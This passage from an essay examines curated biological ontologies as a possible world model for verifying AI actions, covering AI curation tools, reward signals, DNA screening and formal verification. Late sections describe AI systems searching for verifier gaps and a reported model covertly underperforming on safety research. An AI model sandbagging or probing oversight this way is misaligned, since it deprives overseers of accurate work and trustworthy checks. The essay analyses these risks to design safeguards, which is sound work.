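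They compared quality for only the five disease terms. All four participants agreed on the preferred name for four of the five. The agent wrote the most complete definitions and supplied 21 synonyms, while the curators averaged two or three each. Its definition of *refractory epilepsy* included the criteria from an international consensus statement. The curators made more small mistakes, such as "dug-resistant" for "drug-resistant", but linked the terms to other databases more thoroughly. In this test, the curators differed from one another about as much as they differed from the agent.

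One of the five requests, apparently by accident, was for a disease the ontology already included. The request was for "bronze diabetes", an outdated name for hemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron. One curator noticed and added the old name as a synonym. The other two curators and the agent each created a duplicate term.

McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that AI agents outperform human curators on routine tasks. The single "bronze diabetes" ticket is weak evidence for that, although it does suggest that the agent was roughly as good as a competent curator. The team also plans to run several agents on the same request and score their agreement before a person reviews the result. Agreement is a good sign when mistakes are independent, but three of the four participants made the same mistake on this ticket, so a majority vote would have chosen the duplicate.

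The system has since gone into regular use. The May 2026 release of the ontology included 97 terms that agents wrote and human curators reviewed, and another 27 were under review in June. The new terms include particular metabolites and drugs, which will let databases replace some of those vague labels.

### Labels for AI-written content

Every term that an agent adds or changes in the Experimental Factor Ontology lists "AI agent" as a term editor. McLaughlin and colleagues say this label lets maintainers find the terms later and recheck them with a better model, and lets developers leave them out when training new models. The team also wants evidence codes that name the specific model. If one model were found to often confuse two kinds of claim, maintainers could then find the terms it had edited.

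A label on the whole term would be the same whether an agent added one synonym to a definition that a person wrote or a curator rewrote most of an agent's draft. In a world model, each axiom should record the model that proposed it, the sources that model used and the person who approved it. Recording the approver matters because of what Toro and colleagues found. If a reviewer turns out to have accepted several bad axioms in an unfamiliar subject, the maintainers will want to check that reviewer's other approvals in that subject.

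The agents also write a report for each term, quoting the sentence that supports each part of the definition. This lets a curator check a claim without rereading a whole paper, but McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that curators can't check every report. A claim can also be wrong even if its identifier and quotation are real. As they point out, *kidney neoplasm* is a valid term, but it doesn't mean the same as *kidney cancer*, since a neoplasm may be benign.

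Other databases label AI-written content in their own ways. Wood and colleagues ask for a common method, which would matter most when one database copies a claim from another and has to copy the label with it.

### Reading papers by flowchart

Annotation is harder to automate than term writing because it requires judging experiments. In *GOFlowLLM*, Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues (2026) chose a part of the Gene Ontology where curators had already written down how to make that judgement. It covers microRNAs, short RNA molecules that silence genes by binding to the messages copied from those genes. Curators follow a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an experiment with a reporter gene showed that the microRNA acts on its target. The answers lead to one of three terms. One is general, and the other two specify whether the cell destroys the message or only stops translating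 it into protein.

The program gives a language model each question and the relevant section of the paper. The model reasons at some length, but the software lets it answer only "yes" or "no". The model must also quote a passage from the paper to support its answer, and the software prevents it from selecting text that isn't there.

Green and colleagues ran the program on 6,996 papers that curators had not yet annotated. In 58 hours it proposed 2,538 annotations from 1,785 of them, about as many as curators had made for these terms in a decade. (Wood and colleagues report 1,826 annotations in 56.7 hours, presumably from an earlier run.) Curators checked a random 60 of the 1,785 papers, agreed with the chosen term in 52 (86.7 percent), and found the evidence adequate in 56.

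Accuracy was below average for blocked translation, where only 5 of 10 annotations were right, compared with 39 of 42 for messages that the cell destroys. The usual mistake was misinterpreting a test that measures how much of the message is present. The curators sampled only papers that the program had annotated, so nobody knows how many suitable papers it missed.

The program was also useful for old annotations, since human curators seldom go back to make a correct annotation more precise. On 110 papers that curators had annotated before 2022, it chose the same term in only 25. But the consortium had since added a more specific term, and when curators rechecked ten of the papers under the current rules, they judged the program right in nine.

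With the program's reasoning and quotations on screen, curators needed 5 to 10 minutes per paper instead of about 30. They saved much of that time because they could usually decide without opening the paper, but this also meant they would miss anything the program had left out. In some papers the decisive experiment was in a supplementary file, which the program couldn't read.

The Gene Ontology accepts annotations extracted by a language model only after a curator has reviewed them. RNAcentral, a database of RNA molecules, shows the unreviewed ones on its website, labeled as AI-extracted. This seems a good arrangement, since biologists can use the unreviewed annotations as leads without mixing them into the main collection.

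### Why the Gene Ontology leaves out predicted functions

Other AI tools predict what a protein does directly from its sequence, with no paper to cite. The consortium helps evaluate them through CAFA, a competition in function prediction. Aleksander and colleagues report that the latest round drew a record number of entrants, many using deep learning. The consortium still excludes the predictions from the Gene Ontology because it judges that the tools aren't precise enough.

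de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, show what can go wrong. Another team had used a deep-learning model to assign full enzyme numbers to 453 proteins of unknown function in the bacterium *E. coli*. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared each prediction with the literature and several databases.

| Result of the check | Predictions |
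|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already had the function | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than the existing entry | 27 |
| Correct and new to UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by the evidence | 245 |

Fifty-four percent were wrong, and nearly all the correct ones repeated what UniProt already had. Most of the repeated enzyme numbers had been in the model's training data.

A biologist would have ruled out many of the errors quickly. The model labelled one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* doesn't produce. It assigned another protein the function of an enzyme that biologists had already identified. Mutants without that enzyme lose the activity entirely, so no second protein can be performing the same function. The model also labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor, though none of them resembled one. De Crécy-Lagard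 and colleagues suspect that when the model had little evidence, it defaulted to labels that were frequent in its training data.

The model's developers had tested three predictions in the laboratory and found the expected activity each time, but De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accept only one of the three. One of the other two was for the protein YciO. Its activity was more than 10,000 times weaker than that of the enzyme known to do the job, and experiments in living cells had shown that YciO doesn't do that job there. As with SIRT5, a reaction in a test tube was poor evidence of what the protein does in a cell.

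These proteins were a hard test. *E. coli* is one of the best-studied organisms, so the proteins whose function is still unknown are those that researchers have failed to explain after decades of work. The error rate for ordinary proteins would be lower, but a curator would most want predictions for the hard ones.

InterPro2GO also predicts functions for proteins that nobody has studied, and the consortium accepts its output. A curator can read an InterPro2GO rule, see why it applies and correct it for every protein at once. But the deep-learning model gave labels without reasons, so each of the 453 needed its own investigation. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues found a possible remedy when they analysed which parts of a sequence had influenced the model. A few positions stood out for correct predictions, often at sites known to matter for the enzyme's function, but hardly any stood out for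 wrong ones. If this pattern holds in other organisms, a database could use it to discard weak predictions before a curator sees them.

### What the adopted tools had in common

The tools that curators adopted mostly did narrow tasks. TermGenie filled in templates, and GOFlowLLM chose among three of the about 26,000 terms for biological processes. When the task is narrow, developers can write down what counts as a correct answer, and reviewers soon learn the typical mistakes. But narrow tools are also hard to extend. Green and colleagues expect that their approach would need considerable work elsewhere in the Gene Ontology and would work poorly on new biology, for which nobody has written a flowchart.

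Reviewers could also see the evidence and reject a bad suggestion with little effort. Toro and colleagues point out that programmers accept only about 30 percent of GitHub Copilot's suggestions and still find it useful, because they can glance at a line of code and ignore it. Volunteers could dismiss a Freebase statement just as easily, but they had to do some research to know whether they should. Enzyme predictions were harder still to check, and a single one could take a specialist hours.

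All this assumes that the reviewer can recognise a mistake, but even expert curators sometimes miss one. The two who missed the "bronze diabetes" mistake knew how to build an ontology but evidently didn't know, or didn't check, that name.

We can't tell from a handful of tools which of these features mattered most, and MeSH doesn't fit the pattern neatly. The library automated the indexing of every medical subject and stopped reviewing most of the results, which it could do because a wrong heading does limited harm. Wood and colleagues likewise say that a few bad recommendations hardly matter when a program recommends papers to curators. But they know of no core biological database that accepts AI-extracted claims without human review.

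A world model would need AI help with harder material than any of these tools handle, because it consists largely of causal claims. As of January 2026, Wood and colleagues had found no published example of AI extracting causal relations, with suitable evidence, to the standard that curators require. AI has improved quickly since then, but the maintainers of a world model would have to test for themselves how reliably an agent can write causal claims. They could start with narrow questions for which experts agree on the evidence, such as whether a published test shows that a protein is toxic to human cells.

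### Evaluation as the next bottleneck

One objection to all these tools is that they only move curators' work from writing annotations to checking them. Software can also produce suggestions much faster than anyone can read them. GOFlowLLM took 58 hours to annotate 1,785 papers. One curator would need about 150 to 300 hours, or four to eight working weeks, to review them all at 5 to 10 minutes each.

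Wood and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that evaluation now takes the most effort in developing an AI agent, because the software is easy to write but people still have to rate the output. A team can easily swap in a better model but then has to repeat the evaluation. The same few curators who were already behind have to do this work.

Even so, four to eight weeks is much less than the 890 hours, or nearly six months, that the same papers would have taken at 30 minutes each. In the earlier example of a world model with ten reviewers and 200 proposals a day, cutting the review time from 40 minutes to 10 would raise the team's capacity from 120 to 480 proposals a day. The backlog would disappear unless the number of proposals grew, which it probably would if AI agents wrote them. Maintainers can prevent that growth by limiting how many proposals each agent may submit, or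 by having agents work only on requests from people who need the answer, as TermGenie did.

Faster review is useful only if reviewers still catch the errors. Suppose that 13.3 percent of suggestions are wrong, as in the GOFlowLLM sample, and that reviewers accept all the correct ones. If they catch nine errors in ten, about 1.5 percent of the accepted claims will be wrong, close to the rate at which human curators misread papers. If they catch only half, about 7 percent will be wrong. The tool's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a project that measures only that can't tell them apart.

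Maintainers could test reviewers by adding known errors to the queue, much as Jones and colleagues added errors to a copy of the Gene Ontology's annotations. The errors should be plausible, such as a real quotation that doesn't quite support the claim. Before the next release, the software would have to remove any that reviewers missed. The results would show which subjects need a different reviewer and whether people become careless as the suggestions improve. Wood and colleagues recommend keeping every rejected suggestion, because the rejections show where a tool tends to fail. For GOFlowLLM, a small sample was enough to suggest that curators should read the full paper whenever the program reports blocked translation.

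## Using a curated model to check AI systems

AI tools help write ontologies, and developers have begun to use ontologies to train and correct AI models. These uses require much less of an ontology than a safety guarantee would, but they already raise some of the problems a verifier would face.

### The Gene Ontology as a training signal

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation that funds biomedical research, has trained a language model called rBio to predict what happens when a researcher turns down a gene's activity. For example, the model might be asked whether turning down the gene *AARS* in a line of liver cancer cells would change the activity of another gene, *ATAD2B*. Software can check answers exactly in mathematics or programming, but checking each of these predictions would take a laboratory experiment. *rbio1* (Istrate, Milletari et al., 2025) describes training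 the model with approximate checks instead, called "soft verifiers".

One soft verifier is a small neural network, trained on past experiments, that estimates how likely the effect is. Another is the Gene Ontology. The training software looks up what the ontology records about the genes, then rewards rBio for wording that overlaps with the record, for using the record's keywords, or for assigning a high probability to the recorded text.

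All three measure resemblance to a text. None uses the ontology's axioms or a reasoner, or checks whether rBio's yes-or-no answer is right, so the model could earn a good reward for reciting correct facts about *AARS* even if it then gives the wrong answer.

Training on the Gene Ontology led rBio to find more of the real effects, but also to report more effects that weren't there. Training it on experimental data afterwards restored the balance, but the reverse order gave worse results. The best published scores came from versions that didn't use the ontology. When prompted to reason step by step, the version trained on experiments reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real effects and on non-effects) of 91 percent. The version trained on the neural network's predictions reached 89 percent, and the previous best system reached 80 percent.

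Aleksander and colleagues call the Gene Ontology's role here a "constraint layer" that grounds the model in real biology. That description seems too strong for a reward based on similar wording. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, an article about rBio, acknowledges that training on soft outcomes risks producing an inaccurate model.

Using a world model as a training signal would add a further risk, because reinforcement learning would also reinforce actions that are rewarded only because of errors in the model. A verifier that relied on the same model would approve those actions too. Maintainers should therefore keep a separately written model, or at least part of one, out of training and use it for the final check.

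Annotations can also serve as an answer key. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* describes a model that predicts Gene Ontology terms for a protein and explains its reasoning. Its developers refined it with reinforcement learning on proteins with known experimental annotations. According to the paper's abstract, protein experts preferred the model's annotations to UniProt's in 79 percent of cases. Perhaps the model's annotations are better, but well-written text can also sway reviewers. If an AI system becomes more accurate than the curated model, a disagreement between them no longer suggests that the AI is wrong, and someone has to check the evidence.

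A method from KAUST, a Saudi research university, is closer to what a verifier would do. KAUST's *New publication uses ontology reasoning to evaluate genome-scale function annotations* (2026) explains that the method uses the Gene Ontology's logic to test whether all the functions predicted for a genome could plausibly coexist in a living organism. This kind of check might expose predictions that look reasonable individually but can't all be true of the same organism. A biologist would still have to find out which prediction was wrong.

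### AI agents that consult an ontology and also write it

Lookups across 280 ontologies, with about 11 million terms, stop the Experimental Factor Ontology's agents from inventing identifiers, but an agent can still choose the wrong term. In an example from McLaughlin and colleagues, the top result of a search for "mucus hypersecretion" is a term for an abnormality in zebrafish, with a similarity score of 90.7 percent. The right term for a human symptom scores 83.4 percent. Both identifiers are real, so checking that an identifier exists would not catch the mistake.

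McLaughlin and colleagues also point out a circularity: they use ontologies as a source of truth for AI agents, but the agents now help to write the ontologies. For instance, the Experimental Factor Ontology had only one general term for bronchiectasis, a lung disease. The agents found a relevant paper and proposed terms for eight subtypes, which a human expert approved. An agent that labels patient data with one of these terms and looks it up in the ontology will find that it is valid. It would get the same result if the agents that proposed the term had misread the paper and the expert had missed the mistake.

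The team suggests that agents could eventually create terms fully automatically, whenever a database needs them. This would presumably remove the expert's approval as well. For now, the team reviews every term and uses or plans several other safeguards, all of which have weaknesses.

| Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A person reviews every AI-assisted term | An invented claim can look plausible to an expert |
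| Agents quote a source for each claim | People can't read every report, and agents that review the reports may invent things too |
| Newer models recheck terms labelled as AI-written | A newer model may have learned from the same mistakes, unless its developers left those terms out of its training data |
| Evidence codes name the model that made a claim | Someone has to discover a model's fault before the code is useful |
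| Several agents answer the same prompt and the team compares the results | Agents with the same sources can make the same mistake |

Another possible safeguard is PAN-GO's requirement of direct experimental evidence behind every inferred function. The maintainers of a world model could likewise require every factual claim to trace back to a measurement, and not count an agent's earlier output as support for a later claim. This would prevent circular support for claims such as whether a protein is toxic. It wouldn't help with choices about how to group or define things, because no experiment can settle those.

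### Coverage in DNA screening

The Gene Ontology's new terms for interactions between organisms could help screen DNA orders. They separate a microbe's effects on its host from the host's effects on the microbe, and both from the effects of venom. A search can therefore find the genes that help a microbe subvert its host and exclude the host's own defence genes.

But the search can find only annotated genes. Aleksander and colleagues report that, on average, 49 percent of the protein-coding genes in a bacterium have at least one reviewed PAN-GO annotation, compared with 78 percent in a vertebrate. Other annotations fill some of the gap, but a gene counts as covered even if its only annotation is irrelevant to disease. Curators in the 2005 test of Gene Ontology annotation found only 72 percent of the valid terms in a paper, so even a gene that has been studied can lack a relevant term.

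Aleksander and colleagues don't report how many relevant genes a search would miss. The maintainers could estimate this by asking experts to list genes the search should find and counting how many it misses. The estimate would probably be too low, because the genes experts can list are the ones biologists have studied most. A screening system should therefore treat an empty result as "unknown" and also rely on other methods and human reviewers.

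### What a world model needs that an ontology lacks

An ontology can state that a substance is toxic, but whether it harms anyone usually depends on the dose and the length of exposure. The Gene Ontology's causal models show that one activity promotes or inhibits another, but not how strongly or how fast. Ammann wants ARIA's language to express continuous change, chance, and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. A specification could then limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The maintainers would have to keep these numbers correct, along with their units and the conditions under which they hold, and ontology curators have much less experience with that.

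Even a causal model without numbers can make predictions that turn out to be wrong. PomBase's staff joined their pathway models into one model of fission yeast. In some unbranched pathways that the yeast apparently needs to survive, they found genes that it can live without. Either the yeast has another way to carry out the steps those genes perform, or the model is wrong. A plain list of gene functions would not have revealed the conflict.

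A world model may also have to predict what people do. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that a model with the power to veto an AI system's actions must cover the social world, because many possible harms are social. Worden thinks theories of society are a poor basis for this because it is unclear where they apply, researchers seldom compare them systematically with large amounts of data, and most don't claim to predict behaviour. A world model could reflect this uncertainty by giving a wide range of possible outcomes, but it would then block more actions. Even DNA screening involves people, since the harm can depend on how a customer intends to use the order.

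Worden wants the world model to consist of explicit rules, because nobody can write a manageable theory of a large neural network. He imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests would show little about the rest of the table, because each entry is a separate fact. But much of a curated ontology is also like this table. Random sampling can show roughly what share of the entries is wrong, but not which ones. A general rule, like those in InterPro2GO, is easier to trust because each test of it gives evidence about every case it covers.

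Missing axioms are often more dangerous than wrong ones because they produce nothing to notice, whereas a wrong axiom can lead to a visibly strange conclusion, such as diabetes being a disease of the abdomen. Ontologies follow the open-world assumption, under which the absence of a statement means only that nobody has recorded it, so a verifier needs a rule for handling gaps. If it approves anything it can't prove harmful, it could approve any toxin missing from the ontology. Requiring proof of harmlessness would turn most gaps into refusals. Some gaps would still be dangerous, because the proof might use a general axiom, such as "every protein in this family is safe", whose exceptions nobody has recorded.

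An AI system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find gaps in the world model. The Gene Ontology doesn't have this problem, because the proteins it describes don't search for its gaps. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a thousand. If the system tries 1,000 different harmful plans, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. The average error rate is therefore a poor measure of safety when a system is searching for errors. The operator could limit how many plans a system may submit, and investigate when it keeps submitting variations of a rejected plan.

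The AI systems being checked may also help write the world model. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. An agent that wrote a world model could do the same by leaving things out, and a reviewer who saw only its proposals wouldn't know. Maintainers could give the same papers to agents from different developers and compare what each one records. They could also bar a system from writing the parts of the world model used to check it. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit of AI help depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are, and she lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

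### A verdict that rests on 50 axioms

Suppose a verifier uses 50 axioms to prove that a DNA order is safe, and each axiom independently has a 99 percent chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If one is wrong, the order may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows it. For 99 percent confidence in the whole set, no more than about one axiom in 5,000 could be wrong. If the error rate were 1.6 percent, as in the test of how often curators misread papers, the chance for all 50 would be only 45 percent.

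Errors in a real model would not be independent. The chance that all 50 axioms were right could be as low as 50 percent if no two errors ever occurred together, or as high as 99 percent if all the errors always did. The table shows some cases in between.

| Case | Calculation | Chance that every axiom the proof needs is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 independent axioms | 0.99⁵⁰ | 61% |
| Five sources, each with ten axioms that are right or wrong together | 0.99⁵ | 95% |
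| Two independent sources for every axiom | (1 − 0.01²)⁵⁰ | 99.5% |
| Two sources for every axiom, with a fifth of their errors in common | (1 − 0.002 − 0.008²)⁵⁰ | 90% |
| Another proof that uses only ten of the axioms | 0.99¹⁰ | 90% |
| The same ten axioms, each rechecked to 99.9% | 0.999¹⁰ | 99% |

Relying on a few shared sources makes any single verdict less likely to lose its support, but it makes failures larger. If every verdict depends on the same five sources, there is a 5 percent chance that at least one is wrong, which would remove the support for all the verdicts at once.

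Redundancy helps most when a second source confirms each axiom. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same effect in safety engineering. If two independent components each fail at most once in *n* times, both fail together at most once in *n*² times. The table assumes that when two sources disagree, curators work out which is right. Most of the benefit disappears if the sources share even a fifth of their errors, which could happen if some of their claims come from the same flawed papers. Curators therefore need to record each claim's provenance, because otherwise two copies of one claim look like independent confirmation.

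Sensitivity analysis tests how much a verdict depends on each assumption. The software removes axioms, one at a time and in groups, and checks whether the verdict still follows. Testing groups is necessary because either of two axioms may be enough to support the verdict, so removing only one changes nothing. If there are 50 axioms and the verdict still follows without 40 of them, reviewers can concentrate on the remaining ten. Where the model contains quantities, the software can vary them to find where the verdict changes.

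None of these figures accounts for axioms that nobody wrote. Reviewers could look for some of these missing axioms by adding hypothetical ones and checking which would overturn the verdict. For example, if adding "this protein is toxic when inhaled" would overturn it, they can find out whether anyone has tested the protein for inhalation toxicity.

### The case against guarantees about the physical world

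*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world, and that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term. Its example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis the paper cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in a Mars mission, so perfect code would still leave the other 80 percent.

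Dickson thinks biology is even further out of reach. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model of the body would need detailed measurements of the body's starting state. He also asks how a buyer could know that a proof about a DNA synthesis machine describes the machine in front of them, and expects that checking this would take intensive, continuous inspection. Ammann lists much the same problem among ARIA's open challenges.

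A reply posted with the essay objects that Dickson criticises a more ambitious proposal than his opponents made, because showing that a machine can't produce certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. That is true, but such a proof covers only those pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues' broader example, DNA screening, needs a model of how molecules cause disease, so Dickson's objection still applies to it.

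Both sides use bridges as an example. Dickson says that structural engineers' models estimate how likely a bridge is to fail but don't guarantee that it will stand. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. These points are compatible because models can make bridges much safer without proving that any particular bridge will stand. Dalrymple and colleagues also count an upper bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But bridge engineers had many collapses to learn from, and it would be unacceptable to rely on catastrophes to improve a model of catastrophic risks.

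Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a milder position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it as one approach among several, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim.

Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems, but doubted it would help much with modelling until it was superintelligent, because experts had already spent decades on the hard parts. AI has since helped produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so AI's inability to prove theorems is no longer a good reason to reject the approach. Progress in modelling is harder to judge, because a proof checker can't verify that a model matches the world.

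### Narrow domains, audits and monitoring

Guarantees are more realistic when the AI system can affect only a small part of the world. Worden compares this to a steam locomotive, a complicated machine that almost never leaves its rails, so engineers don't have to consider how it would behave in a field or on a beach. Operators can restrict an AI system similarly. An agent that can only approve or reject DNA orders has far fewer possible effects than one that can also send emails and run code.

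Software is probably the best place to start, because a program is already a formal object. Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. These proofs concerned the security of the components themselves. To prove that an AI agent's program can't damage someone else's computer, the verifier would also need a model of that computer, including any undiscovered flaws.

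AI agents could help people audit a world model by looking for counterexamples, unusual cases and hidden assumptions, as ARIA's programme intends. People could verify the problems an agent found without trusting it, because a counterexample is usually much easier to check than to find. But if the agent found nothing, that would be weak evidence that the world model was sound, since the agent might have been careless or hiding something. Maintainers could test the agent with planted errors, as they could human reviewers.

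Monitoring can catch some errors that an audit misses. One design in Ammann's thesis combines a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and the proof covers the behaviour of all three together. If observations stopped matching the model, the system could switch to the backup. This would suit a power grid, which operators measure constantly and can often stabilise before much harm is done. It would be less useful in DNA screening, because a company can't easily recall an order it has already shipped.

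### Many linked models instead of one

Some people would rather avoid a single shared world model. *Gaia Network*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes a web of separate causal models that exchange estimates. In its main example, a plant geneticist tests a new strain of maize. She links the quantities in her model, such as average yield, to entries in a common list called the Gaia Ontology. Software combines other studies' estimates of those quantities into a starting point for her analysis. When she publishes, the software sends her updated estimates to the network but keeps her data private.

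Each participant decides how much weight to give the others, so two participants can get different answers to the same question. The proposal predicts that these answers will converge as evidence builds up about which models are reliable. Oversight software would query the network about the likely effects of an AI's proposed action before allowing it.

This design has clear advantages. People would maintain models of subjects they know and already need, and a mistake in one model need not affect all the others. Disagreements would remain visible, and curators wouldn't have to settle every one before a release. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) begins to work out the mathematics of coordinating several imperfect causal models. According to the paper, the problem has received little formal treatment because the existing framework assumes one global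 model.

A verifier's answer, however, would depend on which participant it asked, and a company could ask the one most favourable to its system. The verifier could query several and use the highest estimate of harm, as it could with rival axioms. Private data also makes shared sources harder to detect. If ten studies used the same field trial and the software treated them as independent, it would report a margin of error about a third of the correct size.

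The Gaia Network would also need a shared ontology. Participants can combine estimates of "average yield" only if they mean the same thing by that term, so somebody would have to define the entries, settle disputes about them and retire the bad ones. This would be a smaller job than maintaining a complete world model, but it is the same kind of work Gene Ontology editors do now.

The network's supporters acknowledge that they have not yet developed ways to detect collusion between participants. They also present AI safety as a "fringe benefit" of a system that people would use mainly for science and business. But a farm has much more reason to pay for an accurate model of its harvest than for a model of how an unfamiliar protein might harm people. Public funders would probably have to pay for models of rare disasters, as they do for most gene databases.
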